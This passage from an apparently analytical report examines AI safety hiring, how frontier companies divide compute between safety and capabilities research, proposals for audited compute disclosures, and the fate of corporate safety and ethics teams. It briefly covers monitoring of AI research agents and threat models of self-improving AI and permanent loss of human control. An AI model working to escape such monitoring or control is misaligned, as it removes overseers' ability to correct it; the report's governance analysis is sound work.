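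But this argument applies best to jobs that newcomers seldom get. The interviewees said frontier companies separate safety research from building safeguards into products, and fill the safeguard jobs largely with engineers they already employ. A fellow who joins from outside is more likely to go into research, some of which a non-profit could also do. The companies' own capabilities and product engineers are best placed to move into product safety, and they could do so without changing employers.

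Opponents of taking safety jobs at AI companies argue that safety researchers help their employer whatever their intentions. Their findings may make the model more useful, as training on human feedback did, and their presence may reassure customers, regulators and other recruits. Opponents also argue that these researchers become less free to speak, and this claim has the strongest evidence. Researchers who move to industry publish far less on average, though that result covers AI researchers in general, and many company safety teams do publish. It is much harder to show that safety staff make a company grow faster, because commercial demand and investors' money would probably drive most of its growth without them.

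Another objection is that companies hire away supervisors, who are already scarce elsewhere. If a senior researcher leaves a non-profit for a company, several junior researchers may lose their chance of a job. The loss is only partial, because staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor fellows at MATS and Pivotal. These placements may also lead fellows to join the companies. Coefficient Giving and two other safety donors fund MATS Research, so their donations may be paying for some of the companies' recruitment.

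Government and non-profit jobs offer more independence. A researcher at a public institute can test models from several companies and advise the people who write the rules, with more credibility than an employee of one company would have. The drawbacks are lower pay and, as at Britain's institute, weaker access to models. A technical researcher may also need years to learn how government works before having much influence on it.

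Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the wrong things. The relevant comparison is between what happens if a particular person takes the job and what happens if they don't:

net benefit of joining = (safety gain from this person − safety gain from the next-best candidate) − extra capabilities progress this person causes − good they would have done elsewhere

The terms have no common unit, and people who expect AI to be very dangerous will give the second more weight. The formula still helps explain why the same advice won't suit everyone. A junior researcher competing with hundreds of similar applicants adds little by taking a company job, because the next candidate would do almost as well, but may also give up little if the alternative is another short fellowship. A senior researcher is harder to replace, so both the gain to the company's safety work and the loss to a non-profit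 are larger. For someone who could supervise five people outside a company, the job inside would have to offer something only the company can provide, such as authority over how it trains or releases its models.

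## Dividing compute and reserving a share for safety

Headcounts leave out the research that AI systems do, so compute is becoming a better guide to a company's priorities. Every experiment and AI agent runs on compute. A company or regulator can also decide in advance how to divide it, and several proposals since 2023 would reserve part of it for safety.

### How much of the research AI already does

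Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If three of the 100 people at such a company worked on safety, safety would have 3% of the staff, but its share of the work would depend on how many agents those three people had and how much compute the agents could use.

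In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the work AI does in research and development (R&D), the oversight of AI agents, and the division of compute. The detailed figures below come from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Anthropic measured AI's role in its R&D on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. The 26% is the closest available figure for AI-led research, in which an AI system rather than a person makes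 the main decisions.

To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation, so Anthropic's own model was grading the company's work. The figure also can't be read as a share of researchers' hours or of progress, since one decision about the design of the next model may matter more than hundreds of routine fixes.

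Safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The company calls this figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. R&D compute excludes compute that serves customers. The company's accounts suggest that R&D takes roughly 70% of all compute, in which case the safety share would be about 4% of the total.

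The figure covers a single week, so one large training run starting or ending then could have changed it. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so 6% of the compute could represent a larger share of the people or ideas.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety took 12% of the compute within AI-driven R&D, twice its share of R&D compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven work used 12% of R&D compute. Because of this conflict, the 12% is best left out of comparisons.

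The 6% helps fill a gap in the funding estimates, which covered the cost of safety staff at frontier companies but not the compute those staff used. Anthropic's research compute cost roughly $4.5 billion to $6 billion in the first half of 2026. If the July share held throughout that period, safety compute cost $270 million to $360 million. At that rate, Anthropic would spend more on safety compute in a year than the $505 million that all the listed donors gave in 2025.

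### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

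METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Scripps News omitted this limit in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

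The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
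| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case part of the acceleration would not be real. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Hiring may explain some of it, since Anthropic's workforce grew by more than two and a half times between mid-2025 and September 2026, although many of the new employees did not do research.

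Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement on the evidence behind them.

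METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. He argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that a trend measured mostly on tasks with clear answers also holds for research, which often has no clear answers.

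### Labour and compute in one formula

A simple model of research helps explain why a safety team can fall behind without losing any staff:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means the work that people and their AI tools do together, and compute means only the computing power available for research. The exponents measure how strongly progress responds to each.

Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and hires nobody for a year. AI tools double what every researcher gets done. The company also doubles the compute for capabilities research, but gives the safety team no more compute than before.

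- Capabilities research speeds up by 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times.
- Safety research speeds up by 2^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.46 times.

Safety still has 9% of the researchers, but its output has fallen by 27% relative to capabilities. Safety experiments tend to need less compute, so safety output would depend on compute less than the formula assumes, and the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

The formula also affects how to interpret METR's 80% figure. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, credits the formula to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and summarises a post that applies it to METR's result. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also buys them more compute to test their extra ideas. The formula then attributes 55% of the combined effect to AI and 45% to the added compute. AI would therefore account for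 44% of the acceleration (55% of 80%) and added research compute for 36%, with the other 20% unexplained. METR ruled out compute for training as the cause, but apparently not compute for experiments.

How much of the gain to attribute to AI depends partly on definitions. If a company buys chips only because AI has made experiments so easy to write, one could reasonably call the whole gain an effect of AI. The 55–45 split also assumes that chip prices stay the same as the company buys more. If prices rise steeply, the company will buy fewer chips, and a larger share of the gain will be attributable to AI.

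The formula also assumes that a company can make up for scarce chips with enough additional labour, which may be wrong. Tom's Hardware describes a dispute about this between Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Epoch AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute might not slow self-improving AI until a late stage. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both inputs together, progress will stall when compute runs out. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who reported being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code, which fits Epoch AI's view a little better. If Epoch AI is right, control over compute gives a regulator more power over the pace of research than the formula implies.

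### Proposals for a reserved share

A reserved share is a fixed minimum part of a budget, staff or compute set aside for safety or ethics. Proposals differ in how large the share is and what it is a share of.

| Proposal | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute the company had secured by then, over four years |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least one third | AI R&D budgets |
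| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 25%, as an example | All of a company's compute |
| For comparison: Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI R&D |

OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The phrase "to date" weakens the promise considerably because it excludes compute acquired later. If the company had 100 units of compute in 2023, reserved 20 for safety every year, and doubled its total annually, the reserve would fall to 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. OpenAI's spending on cloud compute more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

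The team does not seem to have received even that much. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then closed the team. The company does not appear to have published how much compute the team used, and the pledge had no schedule or outside check that would have exposed a shortfall earlier.

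In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to increase safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold to raise it from 6% to a third. The comparison is loose because R&D budgets also include salaries, and the proposed third also covers ethical use. A company could meet the target with a mixture of staff, grants and compute.

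The AI Futures Project responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In this debate, pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which models reach a given level of capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

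- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which could mean using all compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes;
- a rule that only models which finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, may do AI research;
- a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, judged by outside assessors.

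The second option leaves only 5% of compute for everything else, including all unpublished research, so it severely restricts capabilities research. The government would measure what models can do and adjust the minimums. The risk limit is more flexible, because a company with a strong safety case could develop faster. But assessors would have to agree on tiny monthly probabilities that nobody knows how to measure well. A steady 1% risk each month also adds up to about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative and spent less than a week on them.

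Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown. According to Gan, he wants to use the time gained for safety research. Days later, Anthropic released its measurements. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents them as support for Amodei's three-step plan. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest research inputs to verify. EconoTimes reports that the measures the company discussed included reserving compute for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents may use. In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

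### How a company could disclose its use of compute

None of these shares means much unless someone outside the company can check it. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step procedure.

The first step is to log every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry would record who started the job, the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify the agent, so the company could trace a chain of automated experiments to its origin. Entries for customer use would also record whether the conversations were later used for training.

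The company would next convert different chips to a common unit. It would have AI classify some jobs and people classify others. It would also estimate its idle capacity, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would give the overall division of compute, explain the method, estimate the error rate and describe a random sample of the projects that the company classed as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be sampled. Dean and Larsen suggest a sample of 30 projects. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute classed as non-capabilities, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), but if they used only 1%, the chance would be 26%. The sample would therefore reveal large-scale relabelling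 fairly reliably, provided the descriptions were honest.

Finally, an independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California already requires and later in financial disclosures or under dedicated regulation. Executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, compute outside the company's own records and capabilities research under another label. They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown under strong pressure to cheat, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

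An error of that size matters more when a rule requires only a small share of compute for safety. If it means 6% of all compute, an auditor could probably tell a company that uses 25% for safety from one that uses 10%, but could not tell 4% from 8%. Frontier companies seem to be near the bottom of that range today.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the reports with an imaginary company before and after it slows down:

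| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the data also used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers. A cap on capabilities research therefore differs from a reserve for safety, because a company could obey the cap without adding any safety experiments. In the blog version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

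Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research first requires verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Even a rule that is not about compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on chips that nobody monitors. This argument is persuasive for rules that restrict research but weaker for a modest safety reserve, which a board could start next month and audit later, though OpenAI's experience suggests that the board should not put off the audit for long.

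### Who should give up the compute

Giving safety research a larger share of compute means taking it from other uses. Gan starts with a company that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

The pace of capabilities research in the model is:

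pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here *F* is the capability reached so far, *x* is the share of compute that capabilities research receives, and *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ represents how much AI speeds up its own development. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The exponent ε is one half, so halving the share slows research only to about 71% of its former pace. Likewise, the cut from 64% to 19% in Dean and Larsen's example would slow it to about 54%.

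In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. One part of the risk builds up every month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and the other comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts from then on.

If the compute for extra safety research comes from customers' share, new models arrive on schedule but people get less use of the current ones. If it comes from capabilities research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models, and perhaps also for the compute that capabilities research would free up when it finished. The slower schedule gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also keeps each risky model in use for longer.

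Gan's answer depends on whether customers would end up with more or less than 63.5% of the compute. If they could use everything that capabilities research released, their share would rise from 45% to 95%. They would then lose a lot from a delay, and less from giving up the safety compute themselves. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, they would lose little from a delay, and capabilities research should give up compute as well.

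The case for taking compute from capabilities research rather than customers is stronger when research starts with a larger share or when the safety reserve is larger. If research has more than about 64% of compute, taking from it does less harm than taking from customers, even if customers could use all the released compute. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that 73% paid for safety and other internal uses, but removing 6% for safety would still leave about 69%. As the reserve grows, each further cut harms customers more because their remaining compute becomes more valuable to them. A small reserve could therefore come from customers under Gan's starting assumptions, while a large one should come at least partly from capabilities research.

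In the headline result, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when customers give up about two months' worth of the period's services and the company uses more of the safety compute early, when the knowledge can protect more of what follows. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the assumption is 25% instead, the same policy lowers the probability to 14%.

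In both results, the policy cuts accumulated risk by roughly half. Models of this kind turn accumulated risk *H* into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−*H*), so a drop from 75% to 51% means *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and a drop from 25% to 14% means it falls from 0.29 to 0.15. This halving follows from Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. The model is useful for comparing ways to pay for safety under the same assumptions, but it cannot forecast the chance of a catastrophe or establish that a real safety programme would halve that chance.

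### Objections to a fixed share

A company could meet a minimum share of compute for safety by relabelling other work as safety, just as it could inflate a count of safety staff. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful work as capabilities and ignore activities that use very little compute, since misclassifying those activities hardly matters.

Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of the sorting. Auditors would check that a company had published all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its competitors. This works less well for research on misuse, where a published defence can help attackers. That research would need exceptions, and companies would have reason to apply them too broadly.

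Rivals that don't comply are a harder problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has said it would pause only if other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence to a less careful one. Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument depends on Chinese developers remaining behind and relying heavily on American work, so it becomes weaker as they catch up.

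The objection is much stronger against a cap on capabilities research than against a modest safety reserve. In Gan's model, taking the reserve from compute that would otherwise serve customers doesn't delay new AI models, so the company keeps its technical position but loses revenue. That loss could be substantial when demand exceeds the available compute. A company that makes a voluntary pledge bears the loss alone, which may help explain why OpenAI's pledge did not last. A rule that applies to all competitors would spread the loss among them.

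Slower AI development could also delay cures. Amodei entered the field because he hoped AI would speed up medicine, and if it does, people will die of diseases that a faster programme would have cured in time. Gan counts delay as a loss of services to customers, which may undervalue a cure. But much of the benefit may come from wider use of existing models. Dean and Larsen's example more than doubles the compute for customers, so hospitals and laboratories could get more access even though the next model would arrive later. The net effect on patients depends on whether medicine mainly needs better models or more people who can put current ones to use.

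The last objection is that a safety team might have no good use for the compute. The formula above implies that doubling a team's compute without adding labour raises its output by only 37%. Reserving chips would also not ease the shortage of supervisors. A team that would lose any quota it didn't use may run large, uninformative experiments to keep it.

AI agents could supply some of the missing labour, but people would still have to judge their work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Software that monitors the company's agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. More compute for safety would give the same reviewers more results to read.

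A sensible reserve would therefore start near what the team can use and rise on a published schedule as the team hires and trains supervisors. Unused compute could go to outside researchers, who often lack enough chips. Early spending does better in Gan's model, which is a good reason not to delay the schedule, but that advantage disappears if nobody can do useful research with the compute.

A compute reserve would do little for ethics research under any of these plans. A sociologist who studies how an automated system refuses welfare claims needs records, interviews and access to the agency far more than compute. Of these proposals, only the one from Bengio and co-authors explicitly covers ethical use, and it reserves money rather than compute. A company that wanted to protect this work would have to reserve posts or a budget for it separately.

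## Safety and ethics units inside companies

Reserving money, staff positions or compute for safety and ethics does little unless someone inside the company can use them and object when managers take them back. Companies have tried five main ways of giving people that job, often several at once.

| Arrangement | What it is meant to secure | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team | Time for long-term or unwelcome questions | Product teams consult it late, or managers close it in a reorganisation |
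| Specialists in product teams | Early influence on design | Each one reports to a manager whose main target is the launch date |
| Review board | Consistent decisions on risky projects | It has no veto, or sees projects only when they are nearly finished |
| Outside trustees | Control by people with no financial stake | Seats stay empty, or other people can overrule the trustees |
| Protected channels for staff | Warnings that managers would rather not hear | Nobody acts on the reports, and staff resign and speak in public |

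Under all five, a team without its own budget line depends on the goodwill of its department, which can cut the team without anyone having to announce a change of policy.

### Advice that a company can ignore

Google's external ethics council had no veto and lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

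The case mainly illustrates how easily a company can dissolve a council that exists only because the company announced it. The council never met, so the case is poor evidence about the value of outside advice.

The next dispute at Google concerned an internal team, the Ethical AI group. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the group, which published research on the harms of AI systems, including the kinds Google built. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for staying. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation, though she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, although they required two weeks. More than 2,600 employees signed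 a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

A few months later, Google said it would double its responsible AI research staff to about 200. By headcount alone, the unit would have seemed to improve shortly after it lost both its leaders. The dispute was about whether the team could publish a finding awkward for an important product line, and managers outside the team could veto publication.

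### Closing a team while keeping an office

Microsoft had two units with similar purposes and closed one of them, the ethics and society team, as Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). In 2020 the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, who helped product teams apply Microsoft's general principles to particular designs. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them into product teams and left about seven. A senior manager told the team that top executives wanted to get the newest OpenAI models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

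Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office writes the company's internal rules on AI and reviews sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's legal position or cause injury. In June 2022, Microsoft published a new version of those rules and announced that it would retire tools meant to infer people's emotions from their faces. The company's first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 submissions to the sensitive-uses process since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. The office was still issuing these reports in 2025.

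The office probably lasted because product teams have to follow its rules as part of the ordinary release process, and because customers and regulators ask for the documents it produces. The ethics and society team offered help that a hurried product manager could skip. But the office's survival is only weak evidence of influence, because the 900 submissions do not show how many projects the office stopped or changed.

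Microsoft responded to the criticism by saying it had added responsible AI staff to its product teams and central office. Its published count rose from nearly 350 people in spring 2023 to more than 400 at the end of that year. The increase supports Microsoft's account, but the count is not limited to ethics staff, so it doesn't show whether anyone still did the closed team's work.

### OpenAI after Superalignment

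OpenAI has closed or reorganized its safety teams more often than any other frontier company with a public record. It set up the Superalignment team in 2023 with the 20% compute pledge and dissolved it in May 2024, the same month that both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

| Unit | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of systems much more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 |
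| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | Created in September 2024, disbanded by February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this |

Other bodies took over some of the responsibility. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes a safety and security committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. In September OpenAI turned it into a board committee under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper the committee has more power than Superalignment had, since a research team can only report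 a problem, but its part-time directors depend on staff to find the problem first.

The largest recent change came in July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026) also describes one executive in charge of both, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The merger could help safety researchers by giving them earlier access to new models and a superior who can order changes in training. It could also leave safety represented by an executive whose success depends mainly on how fast the models improve. The result will depend on which the company puts first when safety and faster improvement conflict, and outsiders seldom learn of such decisions.

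The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 17 August 2026). OpenAI said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 18 August 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatures on an open statement by AI employees as of 28 July 2026. One OpenAI signatory gave "Misalignment Preparedness" as their area, and another was "Head of Safety". This is slight evidence in OpenAI's favour, because some work under those names seems to have continued after the reorganisation, unless the titles were out of date. The two titles don't show how many people did the work or whether they could hold up a release.

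### How to tell whether the work has spread

Companies that close a safety or ethics team usually say that everyone is now responsible for its work. Sharing the work can have advantages. Product managers can end up sending a central team the problems they don't want to think about, and its specialists may not see a design until it is expensive to change. A programmer who tests for bias while writing the code can fix more than a reviewer who arrives in the last week.

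The same announcement is also a convenient way to describe a cut. Suppose a company moves 20 ethics specialists into product teams, where each can spare one day a week for ethics. It can truthfully say that all 20 still work on ethics, but their combined time has fallen from 20 full-time equivalents to four. A company that wanted outsiders to believe that the work had spread could publish:

- where the members of the team went, and how much time they spent on the same work a year later;
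- who can now delay a release on safety or ethics grounds, and who can overrule that person;
- the budget before and after the change;
- how many projects reviewers saw, at what stage, and how many they changed or stopped.

Microsoft has published part of the last item, along with headcounts that do not separate ethics from safety. The best evidence on Superalignment comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He also estimated that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If both statements are right, some of the work moved to other teams and close to half the staff left. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safe systems, but the article contains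 no competing count.

### What ethics staff say about the job

Interviews with ethics staff suggest why moving specialists into product teams often disappoints. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", their term for Silicon Valley employees made responsible for ethics at their companies. These employees had to translate outside criticism into terms their colleagues accepted. Three habits of thought limited what they could do: confidence that clever engineers can judge ethical questions without help, a preference for technical fixes, and the assumption that ethics must not cost the company too much. Ethics owners could win support for a checklist or a software tool much more easily than for dropping a product.

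Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They found that written policies often did not match what teams did. Their interviewees struggled to get attention before a product launch, and found ethics hard to express in the numerical targets companies use to judge staff. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships they relied on. Because their companies gave them responsibility without much authority, they took a personal risk each time they raised a problem, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

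*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, drew on accounts from 26 practitioners in 19 organisations. Many described responsible AI work that began only after bad publicity or a complaint. Some did this work in addition to their official jobs, without being rewarded for it in performance reviews.

These studies cannot show how common the problems are, because people with grievances may be more willing to talk to researchers than specialists who get on well with their product teams. The studies also covered ethics staff, whose position differs from that of an alignment researcher with rare technical skills and several job offers. But they all indicate that an embedded specialist needs somebody outside the product team to appeal to. A small central office with its own budget, combined with specialists in product teams who can call on it, would meet that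 need better than either arrangement alone.

### Trustees with power over the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most ambitious attempt to put outsiders in control. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial interest in the company and whose power to choose its directors would grow over time. According to the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, the members were to be experts in AI and ethics (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

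The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the October 2026 registration filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could not forbid its release and would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen.

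*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check how the trustees choose their successors or what other promises bind them.

Although the trust was entitled to a majority of the board, a vacancy left it without one for about five months in 2026. One of its four directors resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive can normally break a tie.

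The trustees' expertise has also changed. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields they are meant to know, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The two early trustees who were AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had both left by the end of May 2024, and the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that nobody had replaced them. In October 2026 one of the five places was vacant. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other four trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are well qualified for their main task of choosing directors and can ask specialists for advice, but they are less able to notice for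 themselves that a safety argument is weak.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees acting together could override the trustees. The seven founders hold their majority of the general vote through a single share of their own, and other employees will receive a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it, but the trust's share has no end date. The trust may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now, which is poor timing for a safeguard if the most dangerous models arrive within two or three years.

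Employees can constrain even a board with full legal control, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2023, directors of the non-profit that governed OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision (Fortune, 2026). The directors who had put safety first lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they used their power against a popular chief executive whose staff owned valuable shares.

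### Staff who leave and staff who sign

Employees can also use that power in favour of safety, usually by resigning. Kokotajlo described the 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety staff as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that his colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a chilling effect on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

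The departures weakened OpenAI more than they weakened the field. Goldman names ten people who left the company's safety work in 2024. At least three of them, Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, appear as Anthropic employees in the 2026 signature list. A resignation can thus move safety research to a competitor that values it more, and it puts some pressure on the former employer. But the people who remain lose allies, and Kokotajlo warned of groupthink among them.

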